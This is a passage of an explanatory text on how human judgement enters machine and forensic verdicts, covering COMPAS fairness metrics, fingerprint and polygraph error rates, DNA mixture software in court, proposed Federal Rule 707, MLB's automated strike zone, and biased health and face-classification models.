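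The school ran the program alongside the human selectors in 1979, and its decisions matched theirs on 90% to 95% of applications. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. Two of the school's doctors, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, became concerned about how London medical schools were choosing students. In 1986 the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, learned about the program and opened an inquiry.

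The application form did not ask about race, but the program used surnames and places of birth to separate applicants it classed as Caucasian from the rest. The inquiry found that applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name. Women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson, who described the case in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988, pointed out that the program had only reproduced bias already in the system.

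The high rate of agreement, which had seemed to show that the program worked, meant that it had reproduced the selectors' prejudices along with their sensible preferences. The program also made those prejudices easier to prove, because investigators could read how many points it assigned for a foreign name, while a selector who marks down such a name may not admit it or even know it. St George's admitted a higher proportion of students with non-European names than most other London medical schools, so selectors elsewhere may have been doing the same or worse by hand.

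### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use when deciding on bail, sentencing and supervision. The software combines criminal records with answers to a questionnaire, which does not ask about race, and gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the weights as a trade secret, so few outsiders could read them.

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with whether they were charged with a new crime in the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high risk, as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of the black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who were not. It made the opposite error more often for white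 defendants, giving a low score to 47.7% of those who were rearrested, compared with 28.0% of the black defendants who were.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica was using the wrong measure. A judge does not know whether a defendant will be rearrested, and so needs to know how often people with the same score are. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were later rearrested. Northpointe argued that the score therefore meant much the same for both groups. A score has predictive parity when its flags are right equally often in every group.

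For the same group of defendants, ProPublica calculated what percentage of those who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe calculated what percentage of those who had been flagged reoffended. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's percentage, as does a judge about Northpointe's when deciding how to interpret a flag.

### Why both sides could be right

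The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the two measures are linked by an equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. FPR is the false positive rate, the measure ProPublica compared. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the instrument fails to flag.

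The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the instrument correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people flagged by mistake. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

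Suppose a statistical score is used to predict an outcome in two groups of 1,200 people. The outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 30% of group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags have the outcome, and the score misses 30% of the people who have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 600 | 360 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 420 | 252 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 280 | 168 |
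| Not rearrested, in total | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

In both groups, 60% of flags are correct, and the instrument fails to flag 30% of the people who will be rearrested. Yet among people who will not be rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Group A has more correct flags, so it also has more wrong ones, because the share of flags that are wrong is the same in both groups. Those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people, since fewer people in group A will not be rearrested.

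One could require equal error rates instead. If the false positive rate were 20% in both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 30%, the instrument would wrongly flag 120 people in group A rather than 280. Flags would then be correct 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too lenient with group A or too harsh with group B.

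Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that applies to the scores themselves and does not depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group. The third is the same requirement for people who do not have the outcome. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

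This follows from a few lines of algebra. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Call the average score x for people without the outcome and y for people with it. Then p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to p(1 + x − y) = x. If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. The three researchers also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds.

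These results apply to people as well as to software. If a judge's predictions are right equally often for two groups with different base rates, and miss equal shares of those who will reoffend, the false positive rates will differ as they would for COMPAS. So replacing a score with a judge does not remove the conflict, though the conflict may become harder to measure.

The mathematics does not show that COMPAS was fair, or that the gap in Broward County had to be as large as it was. About 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones were rearrested, so the base rates did differ. But COMPAS also missed a much larger share of the white defendants who were rearrested. If it had missed only 28% of them, as it did for black defendants, and its flags had been right just as often, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23.5%. That would have reduced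 the gap between the groups from 21 percentage points to 13. (Simply lowering the threshold for white defendants would not achieve this, because more of the flags would then be wrong. It would take a more accurate instrument.)

The equation also doesn't determine which kind of equality matters more, which depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag means more time in jail, a high false positive rate seriously harms people who would have stayed out of trouble. If it means help finding a job, a high false negative rate may be the greater worry, because people who need the help won't get it.

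### Arrests and offences

The base rates in this argument are rates of arrest, and an arrest records only what police found and acted on. A person who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a success for the parole system. If COMPAS had flagged that person, the flag would count as a false positive. Burgess's tables had the same weakness. An Illinois parole officer could overlook a breach of the rules or ask for a warrant, and only the warrant would show up as a violation.

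Arrest records can distort comparisons between groups if police watch one group more closely. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups commit another offence, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 40% and 25%. A designer who fits a score to these records will conclude that the first group is riskier, and checking the score against later arrests will appear to confirm this.

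The effect can also sustain itself. Gross describes what the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls the ratchet effect. Police concentrate on a group they believe offends more, so they arrest more of its members, and the arrests strengthen their belief. If police in this example patrolled wherever last year's arrests had been highest, they would keep arresting more people from the first group than from the second, even though the two groups offended equally.

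How accurately arrests reflect offending depends on the offence. The American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2010 black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although surveys showed that the two groups used it at similar rates. The distortion is probably smaller for robbery or serious assault, because victims often report those crimes and police do not have to go looking for them. A score for violent reoffending may therefore rest on sounder records than a score for any new arrest, but violent crimes are rarer and so harder to predict.

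## Did forensic instruments replace the examiner's opinion?

In the 1870s, the Paris police often couldn't match repeat offenders to their arrest records. An offender could give a false name, and the police had tens of thousands of photographs, too many to search by face. Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at police headquarters, proposed identifying people by their body measurements instead. His system recorded eleven dimensions, including the length of the head, the left foot and the left middle finger, and classed each as small, medium or large. This gave 177,147 possible combinations, so in principle a clerk could go almost straight to the right record card.

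In practice the cards bunched together, because a man with long arms usually has long feet too. Francis Galton noticed this, and it helped lead him to the statistical idea of correlation. The measurements also depended on who took them, since a clerk who pressed the callipers a little harder could put the same man in a different drawer.

Galton preferred fingerprints, which do not change with age and which criminals leave behind. In his 1892 book *Finger Prints*, he put the chance of two fingers having the same pattern at about 1 in 64 billion. But that figure is for whole, clear prints, and the prints left at crime scenes, known as latent prints, are usually partial or smudged. Even if no two fingers are alike, an examiner may still wrongly conclude that prints from two different fingers match. A court needs to know how often that happens, which Galton's figure doesn't measure.

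For most of the twentieth century, nobody measured the error rate of fingerprint comparison on a large scale. In a 1999 federal case, *United States v. Mitchell*, an FBI examiner testified that the method had an error rate of zero. He acknowledged that individual examiners might make mistakes, but he counted those separately. By this reasoning, no wrong identification could count against the method, because every one would be blamed on someone's failure to apply it properly. But examiners' mistakes still matter to a defendant, because the evidence depends on both the method and the person applying it.

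### How an examiner compares two prints

The standard procedure for comparing fingerprints is ACE-V, short for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) describe its steps in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. The examiner first studies the latent print alone and decides whether it is clear enough to use. If it is, the examiner compares it with a print from a known person, looking at the flow of the ridges and the points where they end or divide. The examiner then decides that the prints came from the same finger or from different fingers, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A second examiner must verify any decision that the prints came from the same finger, but often knows what the first one concluded.

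Each step in comparing fingerprints requires judgement. A gap in a ridge may be a real feature of the finger or the result of dirt, and a difference between two prints may mean that they came from different fingers or that the same finger was pressed down with a twist. American examiners rely on expertise rather than a fixed number of matching points. England and Wales long required 16 points, but examiners still had to decide what counted as a point.

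Computers changed how examiners search for a matching fingerprint, but examiners still decide whether there is a match. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a latent print with a database and returns a list of the most similar candidates for an examiner to judge. A larger database is more likely to contain a very similar print from someone else, so the wrong candidates on the list are the ones examiners will find hardest to reject.

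### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid bombing

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared an image of it. The FBI's computer returned 20 candidates, and an examiner decided that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. Two colleagues agreed. Spanish police reported in April that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert also sided with the FBI. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free after two weeks.

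The US Justice Department's inspector general found in 2006 that the examiners did not know Mayfield was a convert to Islam when they made the identification, although many people had suspected them of prejudice. The inspector general also found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. But after finding as many as ten points in common, the examiners began to see details in the smudged Madrid print that were not there, because they had seen them in Mayfield's clear print. They also explained away differences. The inspector general thought the examiners were probably slower to reconsider because of Mayfield's religion and because he had once represented a man convicted of terrorism offences.

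### Five examiners and their own old cases

The psychologist Itiel Dror wanted to know whether information about a case could change an expert's conclusion about the same two prints. Dave Charlton, a veteran examiner who ran a police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that it could not and urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. They ran the experiment anyway and published it as *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006).

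Five examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to be tested sometime in the following year without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. During normal work, a colleague then handed each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

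One examiner still called the pair a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and another said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment tested only five examiners and had no comparison group who saw their old prints again without the misleading story. Some of the five might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a later study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing their decision, the chance of four or more doing so would be about 1 in 2,200. So ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, unless these pairs were much harder than usual. The story was also extreme, since examiners rarely hear that a pair of prints is a famous mistake. They do often hear that a suspect has confessed or that a detective is sure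 of the case, and the experiment did not measure how strongly those milder hints affect them.

### How often examiners are wrong

Ulery and colleagues ran the first large test of examiners' accuracy. Two of the four researchers worked for the FBI, which had called for such research after the Mayfield case. The team gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the test hard, they selected the pairs from different fingers by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people, which produced close but wrong candidates like those that had misled the examiners in the Mayfield case.

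The examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They made the opposite mistake much more often, ruling out the right finger in 7.5% of comparisons. Eighty-five percent of the examiners did this at least once, though 65% had said they were unaware of ever having done so since their training. False matches were rarer partly because fingerprint examiners regard them as the more serious error and so demand more evidence before declaring a match.

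The examiners also disagreed about when they had enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Of the pairs of prints that came from the same finger, only 10% were correctly identified by every examiner who saw them. For another 38%, none of the examiners reached a conclusion, and they disagreed on the rest. Whether the police get an identification from a difficult print can therefore depend on which examiner receives it.

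The share of identifications that are wrong depends on how many comparisons are of the same finger, as well as on the false positive rate. In the study, the false positive rate was 0.1%, 59% of the usable comparisons were of the same finger, and 99.8% of the identifications were correct. If an examiner instead worked through 1,000 candidates from computer searches, and only ten were the right person, the study's rates would produce about six correct identifications and one or two false ones. Around a fifth of the identifications would then be wrong before anyone checked them.

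Independent checking should greatly reduce false identifications. No two examiners in the study made the same one, so a second examiner judging the prints independently would have caught all six. In the Mayfield case, three more experts repeated the error, but they were not working blind. The study's error rates may not apply to real cases, because the examiners knew they were being tested and most had volunteered. The study also left out verification, which would normally remove some errors.

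Two national reviews examined this evidence along with other forensic methods. In 2009 the US National Research Council concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. It dismissed the claim of a zero error rate as implausible. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology judged fingerprint comparison valid, largely because of the study by Ulery and colleagues, but said its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than jurors expected. The council set aside inconclusive decisions, allowed for the statistical margin of error and calculated that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on that study, or 1 in 18 based on a smaller study by a Florida police laboratory. It also found that bite-mark analysis was not valid and was unlikely to become so.

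Fingerprint comparison survived scrutiny better than several other methods, though it lost its claim to perfection. It survived as a human skill whose error rate researchers had measured, much as they might measure a doctor's accuracy in reading X-rays.

### What does a lie detector detect?

The polygraph descends directly from the devices Marey praised for tracing the pulse and the breath. It records breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and sweating while a person answers questions. These are signs of arousal, and no known pattern among them is unique to lying. Many in American law enforcement and intelligence nonetheless came to value the polygraph above any other way of identifying criminals and spies when direct evidence was lacking, according to the National Academies.

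Inferring lying from arousal depends on the examiner's choice of questions. In one common format, the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you take the money from the safe?") and also asks vaguer questions that would make almost anyone uneasy ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). In theory, a guilty person will react more strongly to the first question and an innocent person to the second. The examiner interviews the subject beforehand, settles the wording, and then compares the reactions on the chart. A computer can do the scoring, but it scores reactions to questions that the examiner wrote. An innocent person who is terrified of being accused of theft may also react more strongly to the question about the safe, so even an accurate chart can make them look guilty.

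Supporters of the polygraph have claimed that it is almost never wrong. An article from the Center for Inquiry (2005) describes an examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". That may well have been true, but police tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence, so wrong results are seldom exposed. If a guilty person passes, the investigators may look elsewhere and never find out. If an innocent person fails and does not confess, the failure stays on file. Confessions that follow failed tests do come to light, which makes the examiner's record look better than it is.

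After a scandal over suspected spying at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the government asked scientists to review the polygraph. Their report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), assumed a fairly accurate test and calculated the results at two different thresholds for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies.

| | Spies who fail | Other employees who fail | Spies who pass |
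|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Threshold set to spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first threshold, 1,606 people fail, with about 200 innocent people for every spy. The employer must investigate all of them, and two spies pass and keep their jobs. At the second threshold, the number of false accusations is manageable, but eight of the ten spies pass. No threshold avoids both problems, because there are so few spies to find.

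The same test would look much better in a criminal investigation. If police tested 100 suspects, half of them guilty, 40 guilty people and eight innocent ones would fail at the first threshold, so 83% of the failures would be correct, compared with 0.5% in the workforce. The equipment and error rates are the same in both cases, and only the base rate differs. An agency that adopts the polygraph for screening because it has worked well in criminal cases is relying on the wrong evidence.

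The National Research Council called even that evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the council accepted that polygraph tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, but it recommended against relying on them to screen employees. Congress directed the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph program in light of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to abolishing it. An agency might keep the test even if it believed the scientists, because the fear of failing may deter some spies and lead other people to confess, whether or not the machine can detect lies.

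Courts were wary of such instruments as early as 1923, when a federal appeals court in Washington rejected expert testimony on a blood-pressure test for deception in *Frye v. United States* because the relevant scientists had not generally accepted the test. New York courts still apply this standard to new scientific evidence, and in recent years they have held several "Frye hearings" on DNA software.

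### What a likelihood ratio means

The 2009 review exempted only DNA analysis from its main criticism. A forensic laboratory examines around 20 places in the DNA, called markers, where people vary. At each marker a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and analysts refer to them by number. An instrument draws a graph with a peak for each allele it detects.

Suppose a bloodstain from one person shows alleles 12 and 14 at a certain marker, and so does the suspect's DNA. If 10% of the alleles in the population are 12s and 20% are 14s, the share of people with this pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 4%. The 2 accounts for the fact that either parent could have supplied the 12. If the suspect left the stain, the laboratory would be certain to see this pair, and if an unrelated stranger left it, the chance of seeing the pair would be 4%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable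 the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, which here is 1 divided by 0.04, or 25.

In a town of 10,000 people, about 400 would have the same pair of alleles, so a ratio of 25 does not make the suspect 25 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. But the ratios for separate markers multiply, and ten markers like this one would give a ratio of about 95 trillion. This is why DNA from a single person, in good condition, is such strong evidence. The peaks are usually clear, so two analysts will read them the same way, and a laboratory that follows its procedures is far more likely to mix up two tubes than to find a coincidental match.

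### Mixtures and missing alleles

Objects that several people have touched often carry a mixture of their DNA, and the peaks on the graph do not show which allele came from whom. The analyst usually has to start by deciding how many people contributed. Five different alleles at one marker mean at least three people, since nobody has more than two. But contributors can share alleles. If three people have the pairs 11 and 12, 11 and 13, and 12 and 13, the graph shows only three alleles, which two people could also have produced.

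Another difficulty is that one of a person's alleles may produce no visible peak when the sample contains only a few of their cells. Copying DNA also produces small false peaks, so laboratories often ignore any peak below a set height. Raising that threshold removes more of the false peaks but also more of the real ones.

In a simplified example, police find a DNA mixture from two people, one of whom is the victim. At one marker, the graph shows alleles 11, 12 and 14. The victim has 11 and 12, so the 14 came from the other person. The suspect has 14 and 16, but the graph shows no 16. Either he is not the other person, or the test failed to detect his 16.

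Let *d* be the chance that an allele from the second person goes missing. If the suspect contributed, his 14 appeared and his 16 did not, which has a probability of (1 − *d*) × *d*. A stranger who contributed could have two 14s, a 14 with an 11 or 12 hidden by the victim's peaks, or a 14 with some other allele that went missing. Suppose that 11, 12 and 14 each make up 10% of alleles in the population, that the victim's alleles always appear, and that a person with two 14s has two independent chances of showing one. If *d* is 10%, the probabilities of the three possibilities for a stranger are 0.0099, 0.036 and 0.0126, which total 0.0585. The probability for the suspect is 0.09, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5.

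| Assumed chance that an allele goes missing | Likelihood ratio for the suspect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 3.2 |

The result for the same graph depends on how often alleles are assumed to go missing in the sample. Assuming they hardly ever do, the evidence is about five times more probable if a stranger contributed than if the suspect did. Assuming they often do, it is about three times more probable if the suspect contributed. With several such markers, the differences multiply.

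Analysts once handled these problems largely by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from New Zealand, now consider huge numbers of possible combinations of contributors and calculate how well each would explain the peak heights. This is an improvement because the programs apply the same rules whoever the suspect is and do not need an analyst to guess a value for *d* in each case. However, a likelihood ratio reported to a jury does not show the choices people made in producing it. Developers chose how to model missing alleles and false peaks, laboratories set some of the values, and an analyst may still have to enter the number of contributors.

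### Two programs in *People v. Hillary*

On 24 October 2011, Garrett Phillips, a 12-year-old boy, was killed in an apartment in Potsdam, New York. The police suspected Oral "Nick" Hillary, a former boyfriend of the boy's mother. Their DNA evidence was material from under the boy's fingernail, which seemed to contain Garrett's own DNA and perhaps a very small amount from somebody else.

Two leading programs gave the prosecution different results in the murder investigation. Cybergenetics' TrueAllele, which was tried first, did not connect Hillary with the crime. The prosecution then turned to John Buckleton, one of the developers of STRmix, whose analysis supported the view that Hillary's DNA was in the mixture. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) attributes the difference to a subjective choice of data. By its account, STRmix linked Hillary to the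 fingernail when its operator used some of the data, while an analysis of all the data showed that his DNA was not there. Cybergenetics also criticised the use of a threshold that discards low peaks. However, the company was attacking a competitor, and failing to find a person's DNA in such a tiny sample is weak evidence that it is absent.

The defence asked for a Frye hearing. The *Decision and Order* (2016) of 26 August explains that the judge, Felix Catena, limited it to whether scientists accepted STRmix's results for extreme mixtures, in which one person has contributed very little DNA. He then excluded the evidence. When the prosecution asked him to reconsider, a second *Decision and Order* (2016) quoted the argument that the state police laboratory that tested the sample "had never conducted an internal validation of STRMix". An internal validation checks that the program gives reliable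 results with a laboratory's own equipment and procedures. Catena tried the case without a jury and acquitted Hillary in September 2016.

Both companies described the ruling in ways that suited them. Cybergenetics emphasised that the judge had rejected the evidence as unreliable, whereas STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* emphasised that he had found the method generally accepted. These statements are compatible, since a court can accept a method and still refuse a particular result because the people who produced it had not done the necessary checks.

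### Who may read the source code?

Defence lawyers have often asked to see a program's source code, the instructions its developers wrote. Companies have resisted, saying the code is a trade secret. They also argue that a court can judge a program by testing it on mixtures whose contributors are known, just as one can check scales with known weights without taking them apart.

Testing is probably a better way than reading code to learn how often a program goes wrong overall, since few people could predict its performance from thousands of lines. But a test only covers the kinds of sample that somebody thought to include. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its own DNA program, and a defence expert found a function, missing from the published description, that could drop markers from the calculation. The office defended the function, but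 defendants had not known about it.

Courts have reached different conclusions. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defence team be given access to TrueAllele's code under a promise of confidentiality. New York's highest court upheld the conviction of John Wakefield, who had sought the same code and been refused. DiFiore (2022), in *The People v. John Wakefield*, wrote for the court that the trial judge had been entitled to find TrueAllele generally accepted, including its use of low peaks that other methods ignore.

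The programs' defenders can point to extensive testing. The 2016 review by the President's Council found DNA analysis valid for samples from one person and for simple mixtures, such as those from a victim and one attacker. For complex mixtures, it found the programs promising but considered their validity established only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The fingernail sample in the Hillary case was well outside that range. In 2018 the developers of STRmix and 31 laboratories responded with tests on more than 2,800 mixtures from as many as six people, and reported that the program performed well. Many of those who ran the tests had an interest in the outcome, but they could check the results because they knew who had contributed to each mixture, whereas the correct result of a polygraph test usually can't be known.

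Judges now seldom reconsider whether to accept DNA analysis software such as STRmix. In 2025 a New York defendant objected to STRmix results from a DNA mixture of possibly five or more people. Judge Gopee denied him a Frye hearing and left his request for special jury instructions to the trial court. Once courts have accepted a program for some samples, a defendant may find it hard to get a hearing on whether it works on harder ones.

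### Proposed Rule 707

In all these disputes a human expert testified, and the other side could ask how the program worked. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires such an expert to rely on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably. But a party might offer a machine's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 would apply to such evidence.

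The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The published version, reproduced in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), would cover machine-generated evidence that is offered without an expert and would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Such evidence would have to meet the same standard as an expert's testimony. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

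In their comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem yet. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, made that objection formally. Some commenters wanted courts to always require an expert to explain AI evidence, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

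In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It requires advance notice to the other side and an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

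By the autumn the project was in doubt. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether such rules were needed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey that January, only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph or recording as a deepfake. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

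The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, which resembles the old complaint that photographs were "hearsay of the sun". He would extend the hearsay rule, with its many exceptions, to a witness's testimony about an AI system's output. Furman's committee had thought the rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. But Bellin's proposal would at least make a court consider whether to admit the output. According to his summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

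## Where does human judgement enter a machine's verdict?

A machine's verdict depends on up to seven kinds of choice made by the people who build and use it. They decide whether to use a machine for the case, what it should measure, which label it learns to predict, which data it learns from, which inputs it receives in each case, what threshold turns a score into a decision, and how to read the output. Simple instruments involve fewer of these choices (a thermometer has no label), but every instrument involves at least one.

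### What counts as a strike?

In baseball, a pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it misses. An umpire behind the catcher makes the call. Since the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball (MLB) have been able to appeal to the Automated Ball-Strike System, which uses 12 cameras to track the pitch. The cameras can locate the ball very precisely, but a person had to define the zone for the system.

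The old rulebook defined the strike zone as a three-dimensional space above the plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. Umpires never quite called that zone. MLBPA's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, which the players' union prepared for its members, shows that they called something more like an oval, which changed size with the count of balls and strikes.

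Officials therefore had to choose a definition, and they changed it several times during trials in the minor leagues. Blum reports in *What is a strike in baseball?* that the first version judged the ball at the front edge of the plate. A curveball can clip the zone there and then drop, and one player said he had struck out on two pitches at his ankle. Officials also tried a three-dimensional zone before settling on a flat one at the middle of the plate. They lowered the top of the zone from 56% of the batter's height to 51% and narrowed it from 19 inches to 17. An MLB executive said the flat zone minimised the number of pitches that "feel wrong to people", so human opinion about strikes guided the machine's design.

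The strike zone that MLB (2025) announced for the major leagues runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved it. For a batter six feet tall, the top of the zone is 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch whose lowest edge crosses the plate at 37.5 inches is a strike, because any contact with the zone counts. If officials had kept the top at 51%, the same camera measurement would have made the pitch a ball.

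Umpires have adjusted to the new definition. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared the opening weeks of the 2025 and 2026 seasons and found that the zone for a six-foot batter had shrunk from about 454 square inches to 439. Almost all of the change came from the umpires' own calls rather than from appeals. The website Umpire Scorecards now grades umpires against the automated zone, which its *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) treats as a "formal redefinition of what a strike is". The same call on the same pitch could therefore be right in 2025 and wrong in 2026.

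People chose the new zone's edges, but the zone stays the same throughout a game, unlike the umpires' oval. Players noticed this advantage in the trials.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A trained model needs a label, and the most convenient label may not be what its users care about. Many American hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. The software did not use race, and its label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year.

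The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the patients' medical records showed a large difference in health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

This was because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reason, software that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

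To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the next two in line were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match this exactly, because the swaps relied on illnesses from the year the software was meant to predict.

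The researchers also trained new models that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have some reason to prefer cost as a label, but its programme would then be different from one meant for the sickest patients.

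### Photographs from two sources

The computer scientists Wu and Zhang (2016) returned to Galton's question about criminal faces. They trained software on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, including 730 they classed as criminals. Their best model sorted 89.5% of the photographs correctly. They wrote that a computer, unlike a human judge, had "no biases whatsoever" due to past experience, race, religion or politics.

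The police had supplied or published the criminals' pictures, and 330 of those men were wanted suspects, whom a court might never have convicted. The researchers took the 1,126 pictures of non-criminals from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as estate agencies and law firms, where a man has a reason to look friendly. Some critics thought they could see a slight smile on the non-criminals. The researchers' Chinese colleagues saw no smile, but found those faces more relaxed. A model could do well by learning to tell a company portrait from a government one, without learning anything about crime.

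To test whether the model was memorising faces, the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it. It then did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the two groups of photographs differed, but it does not show whether the difference had anything to do with crime. When the researchers averaged the faces in each group, much as Galton had, they could hardly tell the two averages apart.

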